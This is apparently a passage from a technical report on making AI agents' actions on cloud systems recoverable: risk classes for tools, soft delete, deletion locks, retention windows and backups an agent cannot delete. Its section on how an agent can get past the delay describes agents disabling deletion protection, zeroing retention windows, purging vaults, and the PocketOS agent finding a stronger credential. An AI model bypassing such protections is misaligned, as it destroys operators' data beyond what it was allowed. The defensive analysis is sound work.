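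To compare the two systems, Waghmare and Sufi translated hints into classes. Read-only tools became R0. Of the remaining tools, those that interact with external entities became R4. Those that stay inside a closed system became R3 if destructive and R1 if not. Usable hints were available for 481 tools. The translated class matched the registry's label for 363 of them and differed for 118 (24.5%). It was higher for 85 tools and lower for 33.

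No combination of hints produces R2, so all 13 comparable R2 tools were misclassified, judging by the registry's labels. This would be hard to fix by adjusting the translation, because each hint describes one call and compensation involves a second action. To record that a charge to a customer's card is compensable, a server would have to name the refund tool, the information it needs, the deadline, the cost and what counts as success. Trofimov and Novikov checked the hints against eight capabilities that a system needs to keep a chain of actions consistent. They found that none was fully expressible and that compensation was entirely missing.

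If an organisation required approval for tools rated R2 or higher, relying on the hints instead of the registry labels would exempt 20 tools that need approval under the registry and require approval for 41 that don't need it. Ten of the 20 have a read-only hint but an R4 label in the registry, so at least one label is badly wrong for each of them, and only someone who reads the tool's code can tell which.

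Many tools have no hints. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, examined 2,766 tools from the protocol's official list of servers and found that 58.8% had none. Each server annotated either all of its tools or none of them. In Trofimov and Novikov's census of 98,291 tools, 26% had no hints, but a single publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in every hint on them. Among the remaining tools, 47.2% had no hints.

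Where hints exist, they often make no difference. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced how 41 open-source programs handle a tool call and found that the destructive hint had no effect in 39 of them. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol don't want anyone to rely on hints for safety, because a server can describe a tool as read-only and then delete files. They distinguish a hint, which is useful even if some servers get it wrong, from a contract, which has to be true and which some other part of the system should enforce. A promise that a customer can undo a deletion for 48 hours is a contract. The protocol's July 2026 release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026) list no change to the hints, so for now an organisation has to find out for itself which actions it can undo.

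### How far two labellers agree

Waghmare and Sufi tested their registry with a review of 150 tools. Sufi was the only reviewer. An AI system proposed ratings, and after the first nine tools Sufi approved its proposals in batches. Two tools stayed unrated for lack of evidence. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower.

The 51% figure is not an accuracy rate, because there was no set of correct answers to compare against. The registry was a draft, and the ratings contained errors. In one, the AI had proposed R0 for a browser search tool even though the tool could write its results to a file. The figure also does not measure independent agreement, because the reviewer had helped write the scheme and saw the suggestions before deciding.

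The sample also understates the match across the whole registry because it includes every R1 and R2 tool, and those were the hardest to agree on.

| Registry label | Tools rated | Ratings that matched |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

At the two ends of the scale, 58 of 68 ratings matched, compared with 17 of 80 in the middle. Weighting each class by its share of the registry would raise the overall match to about 74%. That figure would still measure agreement rather than accuracy, but the increase shows how much the headline figure depends on the choice of tools.

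The R1 row is the most troubling because the review moved 30 of its 31 tools into a higher class, which would leave almost nothing for an agent to do under the policy of acting first and notifying someone afterwards. Much of the disagreement was over definitions, such as whether an outsider has seen a change to a shared document if the change automatically notifies a colleague at another company. The registry ignores incidental notifications like this and classes the change by whether someone can reverse it. A reviewer who counts them will choose a higher class. Other differences were attributed to who is supposed to carry out the recovery, and to whether a rating should allow for a possible failure.

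Labellers agree more often when the question is yes or no. Yao and colleagues had two language models from different companies label tools as destructive or not, and the models agreed on 89% of them. Two people then labelled a smaller sample and agreed with the models on 51 of the 56 tools they felt sure about. The models labelled the other five as destructive, but the people considered them reversible or harmless, such as a tool for renaming a project. A yes-or-no label is easier to apply because it leaves out the middle of the scale, but the middle is where an organisation can do the most, because keeping a copy or changing a permission can move an action from one class to another. The organisation would do well to write down its answers to the definitional questions first, and then have two people label the same resources separately.

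### An invented shop

Suppose an agent looks after the systems of a four-person online shop that sells printed mugs. The table applies Waghmare and Sufi's criteria to the worst action that each of the agent's credentials permits. The classes are judgements, and a stricter reader might raise one or two of them.

| Resource | Worst permitted action | Without protection | Protection | With protection |
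|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders database | Delete its volume | R4: the backups go with it | Soft delete for seven days, which the agent cannot shorten | R3: every order survives, but the shop is down until a person restores it |
| Image bucket | Delete all the product photographs | R4: there is no other copy | The bucket keeps old versions, which the agent can restore but not erase | R2: the photographs return after some customers have seen broken pages |
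| Encryption key | Delete the key | R4: nobody can read the orders | A waiting period during which staff can cancel | R3: a person has to step in, and the orders may be unreadable meanwhile |
| Domain-name records | Delete the shop's web address | R3: staff rebuild the records by hand | A saved copy that the agent can write back | R3: customers still lose access, but for less time |
| Application deployment | Release the wrong version | R3: staff have to rebuild the right one | The previous version stays ready to run | R2: the agent switches back at a small, known cost |
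| Outgoing email | Send a wrong message to every customer | R4 | An archive of everything sent | R4 |

The protected database improves only to R3 because R3 covers any change to availability, however good the copies are. A nightly backup would protect less than the soft delete because it would contain nothing from the hours since it ran. Orders from those hours would remain R4 unless the shop could reconstruct them from payment records, as Crane did.

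Customers' browsers use domain-name records to find the shop's server. These records are in the same class with or without protection, although a saved copy could shorten an outage from a day to an hour. Waghmare and Sufi note that the scheme doesn't measure how severe an effect is, and want organisations to assess that separately.

The deployment row assumes that the agent can only release versions that staff have already reviewed. If the agent could write and release its own code, the row would start at R4, because the shop's application holds credentials for the orders database and the email service, and new code could use them for anything they permit. Similarly, the image bucket row would be R4 if the bucket also held photographs that customers had uploaded for their mugs and the agent's credential could make the bucket public, even if the bucket kept old versions.

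The encryption key is a few dozen bytes and could easily be missing from such a list, but the encrypted data can't be read without it. Cloud platforms commonly keep the key in a separate service and need it to unlock the database's disk each time a server attaches the disk. If the agent deletes the key, the orders and every backup remain in storage, and a monitoring page may show them all as healthy. A database that is already running may carry on for a while, but once a server has to unlock the disk again, the data is unreadable. Any backups that use the same key are lost as well. Organisations sometimes delete a key on purpose because it is a quick way to dispose of data they no longer want.

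The database's R3 classification in the table therefore holds only while the key exists. An inventory should list each key with everything that needs it. The shop could also encrypt one set of backups with a second key that the agent cannot access with any of its credentials.

Email stays at R4 because the harm comes from what other people now know. Suppose the agent sends 20,000 customers a code for 90% off when the shop meant 9%. An archived copy of the message does not help, and although the shop can cancel the code and apologise, some customers will already have ordered. Trofimov and Novikov describe the same pattern with a supplier who acts on an offer that the sender later withdraws, since the withdrawal does not undo what the supplier did. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme therefore does not let organisations lower the class of a disclosure, whatever copies they keep.

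R4 doesn't distinguish an email that gives the wrong delivery date from one that reveals every customer's address to every other customer, although an apology is arguably a kind of compensation and may well be enough for the first. The email credential should still be classified as R4, because an agent that can send one of these emails can send the other.

The shop can avoid the problem by having the agent put its messages in a queue from which only staff can release them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* counts drafting an email for a person as fully reversible. A bad draft is R1 while it stays in the queue, since the agent can delete or rewrite it and no customer has seen it.

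## Delayed deletion, retention windows and deletion locks

Holding the shop's email in a queue delays when customers see the results of the agent's actions. A soft delete similarly delays the destruction of data after a deletion request. Users can often turn it on with one setting, and during the delay they can usually restore the data themselves, which neither Crane nor Grigorev could do.

### How a soft delete works

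Suppose an agent deletes a photograph on 1 March from a bucket in Cloud Storage, Google's object storage service, and the bucket has a seven-day retention window. Cloud Storage marks the photograph as deleted and leaves it out of ordinary listings. According to Google Cloud, users can list or restore the photograph in this state, but they can't read or change it. The customer keeps paying to store it. Until 8 March, someone with the right permission can restore the photograph, which creates a new live copy under the old name. After that, Cloud Storage permanently deletes the data.

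A storage system can delete and restore an object without moving its data. Iaso (2026), in *Extending immutability*, describes how the storage company Tigris does this. Deleting an object moves its metadata, a small record of the object's name and the location of its bytes, into a separate area that ordinary listings leave out. Restoring the object moves the record back. Tigris erases bytes only once no record points to them, so a record in the separate area also prevents erasure.

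A restore can take more than one step. If an agent deletes a Cloud Storage bucket and someone restores it from the command line, the bucket comes back empty and its contents need a second restore. The web console can restore both at once. A person in a hurry could easily mistake the empty bucket for proof that the data is gone, much as the blank backup screens at Railway and AWS misled their customers.

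Google delays deletion in several layers that protect against different people's mistakes. A trash folder lets users recover items they deleted by mistake. When a user empties the trash, the application still keeps the items for a while so that support staff can restore them. This delay is the main defence against developers' errors. For storage that outside developers build on, Google adds "lazy deletion", in which deleted data disappears from the developer's view at once but Google keeps it for up to a few weeks. An agent with an API credential is in the developer's position, so it needs a layer that it cannot empty.

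### Which mistakes each mechanism stops

Cloud platforms and tools offer several other protections that sound similar but stop different mistakes.

| Mechanism | Stops | Lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Soft delete | Deleting a file, bucket or volume, if someone notices in time | A wrong value inside a live database; often, deletion of the account or project that holds everything |
| Deletion protection | Deleting the resource while the setting is on | Deleting tables or rows inside it; turning the setting off first |
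| Waiting period on a key | Losing the key for good on the day of the request | An outage, because the key stops working at once |
| Object versioning | Overwriting a file, or deleting it by name | Deleting a particular old version |
| Retention lock | Permanently deleting a locked version before its date | Putting a bad new version on top |
| Terraform's prevent_destroy | A Terraform plan that would destroy the resource | Removing the resource from the configuration; any deletion outside Terraform |

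Deletion protection blocks a deletion rather than delaying it. AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* says that RDS, the company's managed database service, will not delete a database while deletion protection is on. The setting does not affect commands run inside the database, so it would not have stopped the DROP SCHEMA command that erased the education business's records. In Aurora, a version of RDS that groups database servers into clusters, the setting applies to the cluster, but AWS's *deletionProtection* notes that someone can still delete the individual servers.

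When a customer asks AWS's key service to delete an encryption key, AWS disables the key immediately but keeps it for 7 to 30 days, during which the customer can cancel the deletion. Anything that still needs the key therefore fails while the key can be recovered, and the customer can set an alarm for attempts to use it. A month without alarms doesn't prove that nobody needs the key, because a running server may not need it for a while and staff may open an encrypted archive only once a year.

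AWS's *Retaining multiple versions of objects with S3 Versioning* describes how versioning works in S3, the company's object storage. Overwriting a file adds a new version and keeps the old one, while deleting a file by name only adds a delete marker, a placeholder that hides the earlier versions. Old versions stay indefinitely unless a person or an automatic rule removes them, but AWS's *Troubleshooting versioning* warns that S3 generally cannot recover a version once someone has deleted it. Version history protects less in some other products. Google found it useful against some corruption but not against most accidental deletions, because some implementations remove an item's history when someone deletes the item.

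A retention lock prevents a version from being deleted before a set date. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can override the lock by adding a header to their request. The S3 web console adds that header by default, so someone with the permission can unintentionally override the lock by deleting a locked version there. In compliance mode, nobody can delete the version or shorten its lock, including the root user, who has full control of the account. The only way to delete the version before the lock expires is to delete the AWS account. Immutable backups rely on locks of this kind.

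A lock protects only one version of a file, so an agent can still write a corrupted version on top of it. Programs that request the file by name will then get the corrupted copy until someone restores the locked version. AWS also offers a lock that lasts while a hold is on and for a set period after someone releases the hold. This suits data whose useful life nobody can predict when they store it.

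The prevent_destroy setting in a Terraform configuration file makes Terraform reject any plan that would destroy the resource it is applied to. It is useful against small edits that Terraform can make only by deleting and recreating a database. But the setting sits in the same block as the resource it protects, so an agent that can edit the file can remove the protection by deleting either the line or the whole block.

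By default, Terraform deletes an RDS database's automatic backups along with the database, according to GitLab's *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances*. GitLab wanted this option off for one of its products so that the backups would survive an accidental deletion. The default may well explain why Grigorev's nightly snapshots vanished with his database.

### What the providers turn on by default

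The table lists the defaults given in the three largest cloud providers' documentation. KMS is AWS's key management service. Azure is Microsoft's cloud platform, where Key Vault stores keys and passwords and a stored object is called a blob.

| Protection | On by default? | Default window | Longest window |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 versioning | No | None; versions stay until deleted | No limit |
| S3 Object Lock | No | None; the customer sets it | No limit |
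| RDS deletion protection | Yes in the web console, no through the API | Lasts until someone turns it off | Same |
| RDS final snapshot | The caller chooses at deletion | Does not expire | Does not expire |
| KMS key deletion | Yes, always | 30 days | 30 days |
| Cloud Storage soft delete | Yes | 7 days | 90 days |
| Google Cloud project deletion | Yes | 30 days, but stored files may go after 7 | 30 days |
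| Key Vault soft delete | Yes; nobody can turn it off | 90 days | 90 days |
| Key Vault purge protection | No | Same as the vault's soft delete | 90 days |
| Azure blob soft delete | Yes in the web portal, no from the command line | 7 days | 365 days |

The defaults for RDS and Azure blobs depend on how someone creates the resource. Microsoft turns on blob soft delete for a storage account created in the web portal but not for one created with its command-line tools. Agents mostly work through command lines and APIs, so the databases and storage accounts they create tend to lack protections that staff get by default when they use the web interface. A Microsoft page comparing soft delete with versioning lists both as off by default, which is wrong for soft delete on accounts created in the portal.

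A person or program deleting an RDS database must choose whether to take a final snapshot and whether to keep the automatic backups. Kept backups expire on the schedule that applied when the database was deleted, while a final snapshot doesn't expire, so AWS strongly suggests taking the snapshot whether or not the backups are kept. AWS also writes that its support staff might be able to recover a deleted database for up to six days. Grigorev's database was recovered within that time, but AWS doesn't guarantee this, so a recovery plan shouldn't count on it.

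Microsoft's Key Vault keeps deleted keys recoverable for 7 to 90 days. Customers can set this retention window only when they create the vault, so if an agent chooses seven days, its owner can't later extend the window for that vault.

### How long the window should be

A retention window has to outlast everything that happens between the mistake and the start of the restore:

retention window > time to notice + time to decide + time to begin restoring

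Suppose an agent deletes a folder of invoices that people look at only when they prepare a monthly report. If the deletion comes just after one report, it could go unnoticed for up to 31 days, until the next one. If finding the cause, getting agreement and starting the restore take three more days, the retention window must be at least 34 days. Railway's 48-hour window, the seven-day default for Cloud Storage and Azure blobs, and even a 30-day window could all expire before anyone noticed. The window should allow for the longest plausible delay in noticing rather than the average, so if the report takes a week to prepare, the window needs another week.

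Some waiting periods can't be made long enough. AWS limits the waiting period for deleting a key to 30 days, so a key used only for a monthly report could be gone before anyone noticed. When the owner isn't sure about deleting a key, AWS recommends disabling it instead, since a disabled key can stay disabled indefinitely and be re-enabled.

Google lists 15, 30, 45 and 60 days as common choices for soft deletion. In its experience, people report or detect most data integrity problems and account hijackings within 60 days, so it sees little reason to wait longer. The choice also depends on law, storage costs and the product's pricing. This guidance comes from services with very large numbers of users, some of whom will complain quickly when their data disappears. A small company's internal archive has no such users to notice a loss. A 60-day window also misses damage discovered later, which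 Google found hardest to repair.

One of Google's own cases shows how a 30-day retention window can be slightly too short. On 6 February 2012, Google Music first ran a redesigned program for erasing tracks that users had deleted. On 6 March, a user complained that the service was skipping tracks. On 8 March, 31 days after the first run, engineers found that the program had wrongly removed about 600,000 references to audio files belonging to 21,000 users, and they asked for the backup tapes that afternoon. If Google had held the removed tracks for 30 days, the earliest would have expired on 7 March, a day before engineers knew what to restore.

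The faulty program also carried out the purge, so an ordinary soft delete in front of it would not have helped. Google added monitoring for runaway deletions and suggests an alert when total deletions across all users pass an extreme level, such as ten times the 95th percentile of past rates. Noticing a bad deletion sooner has the same effect as a longer retention window and uses less storage. A daily check of the invoice folder against the list of invoices in the accounts would cut the 34 days to four.

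The extra storage needed is roughly the amount of data deleted or overwritten each day multiplied by the length of the window. An agent that deletes 10 gigabytes a day under a 34-day window adds 340 gigabytes. Overwrites can take up more space than deletions because the service keeps each old copy whole. A 50-gigabyte export that an agent replaces every night would add about 1,700 gigabytes. Google Cloud therefore recommends putting temporary files in a separate bucket with soft delete off. Instaclustr, which runs databases and similar systems for customers, went further and disabled soft delete on the storage buckets it manages, citing the extra charges and its own seven-day backups. That is reasonable for data that people delete through the application, but it leaves less protection if someone deletes the backups from the bucket.

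### How an agent can get past the delay

Many of these settings protect against an agent only if the agent can't change them. For example, one command turns off deletion protection on an RDS database without interrupting service. An agent that tries to remove an old database and gets a deletion protection error may treat the setting as an obstacle to get past, as the PocketOS agent did with a credential mismatch.

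Detection.FYI's *AWS RDS DB Instance or Cluster Deletion Protection Disabled* contains a rule that alerts security staff when someone turns off deletion protection, along with advice to restrict who can modify databases. The alert would help against a person who turns off the setting a day before deleting the database, but an agent can send both requests within seconds. Withholding permission to modify the database is the stronger measure, but the agent needs that permission for ordinary work such as changing the database's size.

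In Cloud Storage, an agent whose credential lets it update a bucket can turn off soft delete by setting the bucket's retention window to zero. The change applies only to later deletions and can take up to 30 seconds to take effect. The agent therefore can't shorten the window for files it has already deleted, but if it changes the setting first and deletes the files a minute later, they are destroyed immediately.

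Some services also let users purge deleted data early. Cloud Storage doesn't, since a deleted object can only be listed or restored. Tigris has a request that permanently removes an item from its recycle bin, and AWS's *Deleting retained automated backups* gives a single command that removes the backups retained from a deleted RDS database. Key Vault requires a separate permission to purge. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault recovery management with soft delete and purge protection* explains that purge protection, once on, prevents everyone, including Microsoft, from purging early. This matters for agents because a deleted vault keeps its name until it is purged. An agent told to rebuild a vault would find the name taken and could purge the old vault to free it.

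A delay may also cover one route to deletion but not another, as when Railway's dashboard had a grace period and its API had none. Microsoft documents several such gaps in Azure's blob soft delete. Replacing a whole blob normally keeps the earlier contents, but replacing one in the archive tier, the cheapest and slowest storage, destroys them. When a virtual machine writes to a disk stored as a blob, the overwritten data is also permanently lost. In accounts that organise files in folders, an agent can set an expiry date on a file, which doesn't look like a deletion request, but soft delete doesn't protect the file when that date arrives.

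The widest gap is usually the parent resource. Blob soft delete doesn't help if someone deletes the container that holds the blobs. The container needs its own soft delete setting, and neither setting helps if someone deletes the storage account. According to Google Cloud's *Delete and restore projects*, customers can restore a project, the unit that groups their resources, within 30 days of deleting it, but its stored files may be gone after seven. In *Cloud storage bucket recovery after deleting a project*, a forum user named Arine describes deleting a project that seemed unused and finding two weeks later that web pages still relied on pictures stored in it. Arine restored the project within the 30 days and recovered some resources, but not the bucket.

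To protect the parent resource, Microsoft recommends a lock on the storage account, and Google Cloud recommends a lien, which blocks deletion of the project. An agent that manages files does not need permission to delete the project or remove the lien.

### Does soft delete complicate the data?

Programmers reasonably complain that soft deletes cause bugs in their own databases. The usual design adds a column that records when someone deleted a row, and every query then has to skip rows with a date in that column. A query that fails to skip them can put former customers back on a mailing list. If the database requires every email address to be unique, a customer who left can't sign up again with the same address, because the soft-deleted row still holds it.

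Storage companies face a harder version of the same problem when an update arrives after a deletion. Iaso describes a file that one data centre deletes at time 25 while an update from time 15 is still on its way from another. If the deletion left no trace, the late update would look like a new file and restore the old one. Tigris keeps a marker recording the deletion and drops any update that isn't newer.

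Customers can leave soft deletion of whole files, disks and vaults to the platform. Cloud Storage hides soft-deleted objects from listings by default, so existing programs need no new conditions to exclude them. Google also prefers soft deletion that is built into the storage system, because developers who don't know the code are then less likely to bypass it by accident.

The complaint mostly holds for individual database rows. A deletion-date column is also weak protection against an agent that can run database commands, because the agent can issue a real DELETE. An organisation could reserve the column for the few tables where people often want deleted rows restored, revoke the agent's permission to delete rows from those tables, and use point-in-time recovery for everything else.

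### Retained data and duties to erase

Soft delete keeps data that someone has asked to remove, but the law sometimes requires an organisation to erase it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased "without undue delay". Organisations normally have one month to tell the person what they have done. The regulation contains no fixed allowance for backups or recovery windows.

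Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has long accepted that erased data may remain in backups until the normal schedule overwrites it. The organisation must tell the person this clearly and put the data "beyond use", meaning that nobody uses it for anything else in the meantime. This position concerns backups, and data held in a deletion window is harder to call beyond use when any administrator can restore it with a click. An organisation relying on it should at least limit who can restore personal data and for what purpose.

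Google Cloud commits to deleting customer data within about 180 days of a request, including a recovery period of up to 30 days and the time its backups take to expire. This commitment doesn't determine how quickly customers must erase data about their own users.

A duty to erase data gives the window an upper limit as well as a lower one. In *Data retention in a distributed system*, the privacy engineer Lea Kissner finds it by adding up the longest delay at each step along every chain of copies and taking the largest total. Suppose the company with the monthly report uses its 34-day window, runs a purge once a week, and keeps backups for 35 days. A backup made just before the purge still contains the deleted record, so it can survive for 34 + 7 + 35 = 76 days. If the company has promised to erase data within 90 days, it has 14 days to spare. If it has promised 60, it has to shorten one of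 the delays. Switching to the daily check would be enough, since a four-day window reduces the total to 46 days.

Kissner advises leaving slack for outages and checking the stored data directly to confirm that it is gone, because even a correct purge program may not be running. Editing a record also amounts to deleting the old value, so a bucket that keeps every version of a customer file keeps every phone number the customer has ever given.

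Handling legal erasure separately from routine clean-up removes much of the conflict between retention windows and erasure deadlines. Data deleted by an agent stays recoverable for the full window, while a person with permission to purge handles erasure requests. Cloud Storage has no early purge, so its window has to fit the legal deadline. A seven-day window will usually be easy to defend, but a 90-day window may not be.

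Deleting an encryption key can also serve as erasure if each customer's data has its own key. AWS's waiting period suits this well, since the key stops working as soon as someone schedules its deletion, but the owner can still cancel for at least a week. The company has to set up separate keys from the start, because deleting a shared key would make other customers' data unreadable too. Key deletion is also one of the few remedies for personal data under a compliance-mode lock, since nobody can delete the locked data early, even when the law requires it.

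Restoring an old copy can also undo an erasure. Kissner suggests storing the random identifiers of users whose data should be gone, so that a program can check for them repeatedly. A company should run that check after every restore, before the service reopens, or the data of people who asked for erasure will be back in its records.

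## Snapshots and backups that the agent cannot delete

A deletion window only protects against deletion, so it doesn't help if an agent sets every price in a live database to zero. To recover from that, an organisation needs a copy of the data from before the mistake, stored where the agent can't change or delete it.

### Snapshots, full backups and incremental backups

A disk consists of numbered blocks, and a snapshot records which blocks made up a disk, database or file system at one moment. Taking a snapshot with the usual method, copy-on-write, copies no data. When a program later changes block 7, the storage system writes the new contents to a free block and points the live disk there, while the snapshot still points to the old block 7. (The name comes from the way some systems instead copy the old block elsewhere before overwriting it.) Even a snapshot of a very large disk is therefore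 quick to take and occupies almost no space at first.

Google notes that the old blocks take up storage that live data could use, and that the saving shrinks as the data changes faster. For protection against an agent, the larger problem is that the snapshot and the live disk share every unchanged block, so both are lost if the disk fails. A snapshot like this can reverse a bad edit, but it only becomes a backup once someone copies it elsewhere.

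A full backup copies everything, and an incremental backup copies only what changed since an earlier one. AWS's *How Amazon EBS snapshots work* gives the example of a virtual disk holding 10 GiB (a gibibyte is slightly more than a gigabyte). The first snapshot copies all 10 GiB. After 4 GiB have changed, the second snapshot copies those 4 and refers to the first for the rest. The disk then gains 2 GiB, and the third snapshot copies only those 2. The three snapshots take 16 GiB, while three full copies would take 32.

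The difference grows over a month. For a 200 GB database in which 5% of the data, or 10 GB, changes every day:

- 30 incremental snapshots: 200 + (29 × 10) = 490 GB
- 30 full copies: 30 × 200 = 6,000 GB

If an agent rewrote 60% of the database every night, the incremental total would rise to 3,680 GB. Small edits scattered across the disk also take up more storage than their size suggests, because the system copies whole blocks.

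The drawback of incremental backups is that they depend on one another. Google describes a full backup followed by three years of daily incremental ones, which makes a restore depend on a chain of more than 1,000 backups, any of which might fail. PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* warns that the widely used open-source database has no built-in way to tell which old backups the newer ones still need. An agent told to free space by deleting backups more than a month old could remove the one full backup that all the recent ones need. Making a new full backup every week or two shortens the chain and limits the damage.

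### How many orders a schedule can lose

PostgreSQL records every change in a log so that it can repair itself after a crash. Point-in-time recovery uses the same log, so the server has to copy each completed log segment to other storage, along with a base backup of the whole database.

Suppose a shop takes 1,200 orders a day, spread evenly, or 50 an hour. How often it copies data off the server determines the most order records it can lose, and therefore the best recovery point objective (RPO) it can achieve.

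| What the shop copies | Longest gap between copies | Most orders lost |
|---|---|---|
| A snapshot every day | 24 hours | 1,200 |
| A snapshot every hour | 1 hour | 50 |
| The change log every five minutes | 5 minutes | About 4 |
| Snapshots and logs to another region | 5 to 30 minutes | About 4 to 25 |

AWS uses the five-minute interval for its managed databases, and the range for another region is also AWS's figure. Orders cluster at busy times, so if 200 arrive in the busiest hour, a five-minute gap during that hour could lose the shop about 17 of them. AWS's *Continuous backups and point-in-time recovery (PITR)* advertises restores to within one second, going back up to 35 days. The one-second figure describes how precisely someone can choose the restore point, not how much recent work could be lost.

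The shop loses its last few orders if an agent deletes the server before the newest part of the log has been copied to the archive. If the agent drops a table but the server keeps running, the rest of the log still reaches the archive, and the administrator can replay the log up to the second before the drop command.

Log copying can also fall behind or stop while the database serves customers normally. If it stops at 09:00 and an agent deletes the server at 15:00, the shop loses 300 orders, so someone has to monitor the copying. By default, PostgreSQL copies a log file only once it is full, normally at 16 MB, which could take hours on a quiet server. A setting forces a copy after a chosen time, but even a nearly empty file takes up the full 16 MB. A copy every five minutes comes to 4.6 GB a day, and a copy every minute comes to 23 GB. PostgreSQL's documentation describes an interval of about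 a minute as reasonable. The log doesn't include the server's configuration files, which need their own backup if an agent can edit them.

Google Music lost data between backups when a faulty program deleted users' tracks. Google found 436,223 of the lost tracks on tape, but the program had deleted the other 161,000 or so before they were backed up. Most of these were shop-bought or promotional tracks whose originals Google still had, but it had to ask users' devices to upload the rest again.

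### Putting the copy out of reach

PocketOS had backups, but when the volume disappeared, it could no longer see them either. To avoid this, an organisation can separate its copies from the live data to varying degrees.

| Where the copy is | What it survives | What can still destroy it |
|---|---|---|
| On the same volume | A bad edit | Deleting the volume |
| In the same account, as a separate resource | Deleting the volume | An agent with an account-wide credential |
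| In the same account, where the agent's credential can't delete it | The agent's mistakes | An administrator's mistake, or closure of the account |
| In another account | Anything done with the first account's credentials | A provider's mistake that affects both accounts |
| With another provider | Suspension or deletion by the first provider | Someone with credentials for both |

Every row applies only if the agent can't find a stronger credential, and the PocketOS agent did find one. Separation also doesn't keep corrupted data out of new backups.

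The credential used to copy the database log to the archive is easy to overlook. PostgreSQL runs the copying command as the operating-system user that runs the database server. The manual's example, which is explicitly not a recommendation, copies the log to a folder attached to that server. An agent that could run commands as that user might be able to empty the folder. It would be safer to give the live server a credential that can add files to the archive but not delete or overwrite them. Alternatively, the backup account can fetch the copies itself, using a credential that never leaves that account.

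Google kept copies of Gmail data on tape in addition to its internal copies. When Gmail lost a significant amount of user data in February 2011, the internal copies were not enough, and Google restored the data from the tapes. An agent can't delete a tape on a shelf, whatever credentials it holds.

An immutable backup gives similar protection without tape. AWS lets customers lock a whole backup vault in compliance mode, as they can with single files, but the vault lock becomes permanent only after a grace period of at least 72 hours. Until then, an agent with the right permission could remove it. Closing the account defeats this lock too, although AWS keeps the vault's contents for 90 days afterward. The vault therefore belongs in an account that the agent can't close.

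A lock protects existing backups but doesn't ensure that anyone makes new ones. Suppose a vault accepts only backups kept for at least seven days, and an agent tidying up the settings shortens the shop's backup plan from 30 days to three. Every new backup job will then fail, although the agent hasn't deleted anything. AWS warns that the lock doesn't stop someone with permission from sharing a disk snapshot with another account, and restoring a backup can't undo that disclosure. A locked backup set to stay "Always" also keeps incurring charges until someone closes the account, so the vault should have a maximum retention period as well as a minimum.

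### When the provider deletes the data

In May 2024, UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members, lost much of its computing environment because of a mistake at Google Cloud. No AI agent was involved. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), Google staff left one field blank when they set up a private cloud for the fund in early 2023. The system treated the blank as a one-year term and deleted the private cloud when the year was up. Google normally warns customers before deletions they request, but UniSuper got no warning because it hadn't requested this one.

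The companies' joint statement of 8 May, published by UniSuper (2024), says the fund kept duplicates in two geographies and the deletion removed both. It says backups with "an additional service provider" minimised the data loss. Google Cloud's later account says the deletion affected one private cloud, across two zones of a single region. According to that account, backups in Google's own object storage in the same region survived and were instrumental in the restoration, along with third-party backup software. UniSuper's page now carries a note that Google's account clarifies the joint statement. Neither company says how much data came from which copy, or whether the additional provider stored backups or only supplied the software, so it is unclear how much the recovery depended on copies held outside Google.

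The case is good evidence for keeping copies outside the resource that someone might delete. The duplicates inside the private cloud were deleted with it, while the backups in a separate service survived. The case is weaker evidence that the copies must be kept with another provider. Even with good backups, staff at both companies worked around the clock for several days to rebuild the fund's networks, security settings and applications.

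Railway's outage of 19 May 2026 makes a better case for a second provider. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) explains that an automated action at Google Cloud wrongly suspended Railway's account. Google restored access within about ten minutes, but some disks stayed unavailable for roughly an hour and a half, and the outage lasted about eight hours. The action affected many Google Cloud accounts at once, so a copy in a second Google account might have been unreachable as well. Customers couldn't open Railway's dashboard until 02:55 the next morning, so those whose only backups were at Railway couldn't use it to restore them before then. Khanduri and De Arkland don't report any lost data.

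A second provider means another bill and another set of credentials to manage. One nightly copy there may be enough for a small company, since it would need that copy only if the more recent ones were unavailable.

### Capture before action

Even a good schedule leaves a gap between the last copy and the agent's next command. Capture before action closes it by making a fresh copy a condition of going ahead. Waghmare and Sufi want the organisation to declare which state to save, how to restore it and how long to keep it. Suppose an agent wants to delete a column of delivery notes from the orders database. A program outside the model could handle the request like this:

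1. It looks up what to save, in this case the orders database, and for how long.
2. It requests the copy and waits until the platform confirms that the copy is complete.
3. It records the copy's identifier in the audit log, next to the agent's request.
4. It sends the agent's command.

If the copy fails or takes too long, the program stops and treats the deletion as irreversible (R4), which means asking a person. The confirmation has to come from the platform rather than the agent, and the copy has to be somewhere the agent can't delete it.

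Full copies can be too slow for this. In Google's example, exporting a database snapshot takes 40 minutes and backing up the underlying file system takes hours. Using the log is quicker if the database already copies it. With PostgreSQL, the program can make the database close its current log file, wait for that file to reach the archive, and note the time. On AWS's managed databases, it can hold the command until the latest restorable time AWS reports for the database is later than the agent's request. If logs are copied every five minutes, the wait should usually be about five minutes at most.

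A snapshot or backup covers only the state that someone specified. Restoring a file from a saved copy doesn't reverse a payment or undo the effects of an automated process that started when the file changed.

In one simulation, capture saved people very few decisions. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs from two test suites. Testers had planted malicious instructions in some of the runs. The runs included 59 additions to files, and 15 of those met the conditions for capture. All 15 files could be restored exactly, so the policy no longer required a person to approve those calls. But 14 of the 15 calls came from the runs with planted instructions, where a check might have been useful, although they were not necessarily the malicious steps. In the ordinary runs, approval requests fell only from 1,904 to 1,903.

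### What it costs to snapshot an agent's workspace

An agent often works in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and running programs. A sandbox is usually small enough to capture before or after every command.

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a sandbox that copies the whole workspace before any command that might change something. With a 250 MB workspace, installing a software package took 6.51 seconds instead of 4.69, a delay of about 1.8 seconds. Yan reports this as an overhead of 14.5%, but those timings give about 39%. At the same copying speed, a 25 GB workspace would delay each such command by about three minutes.

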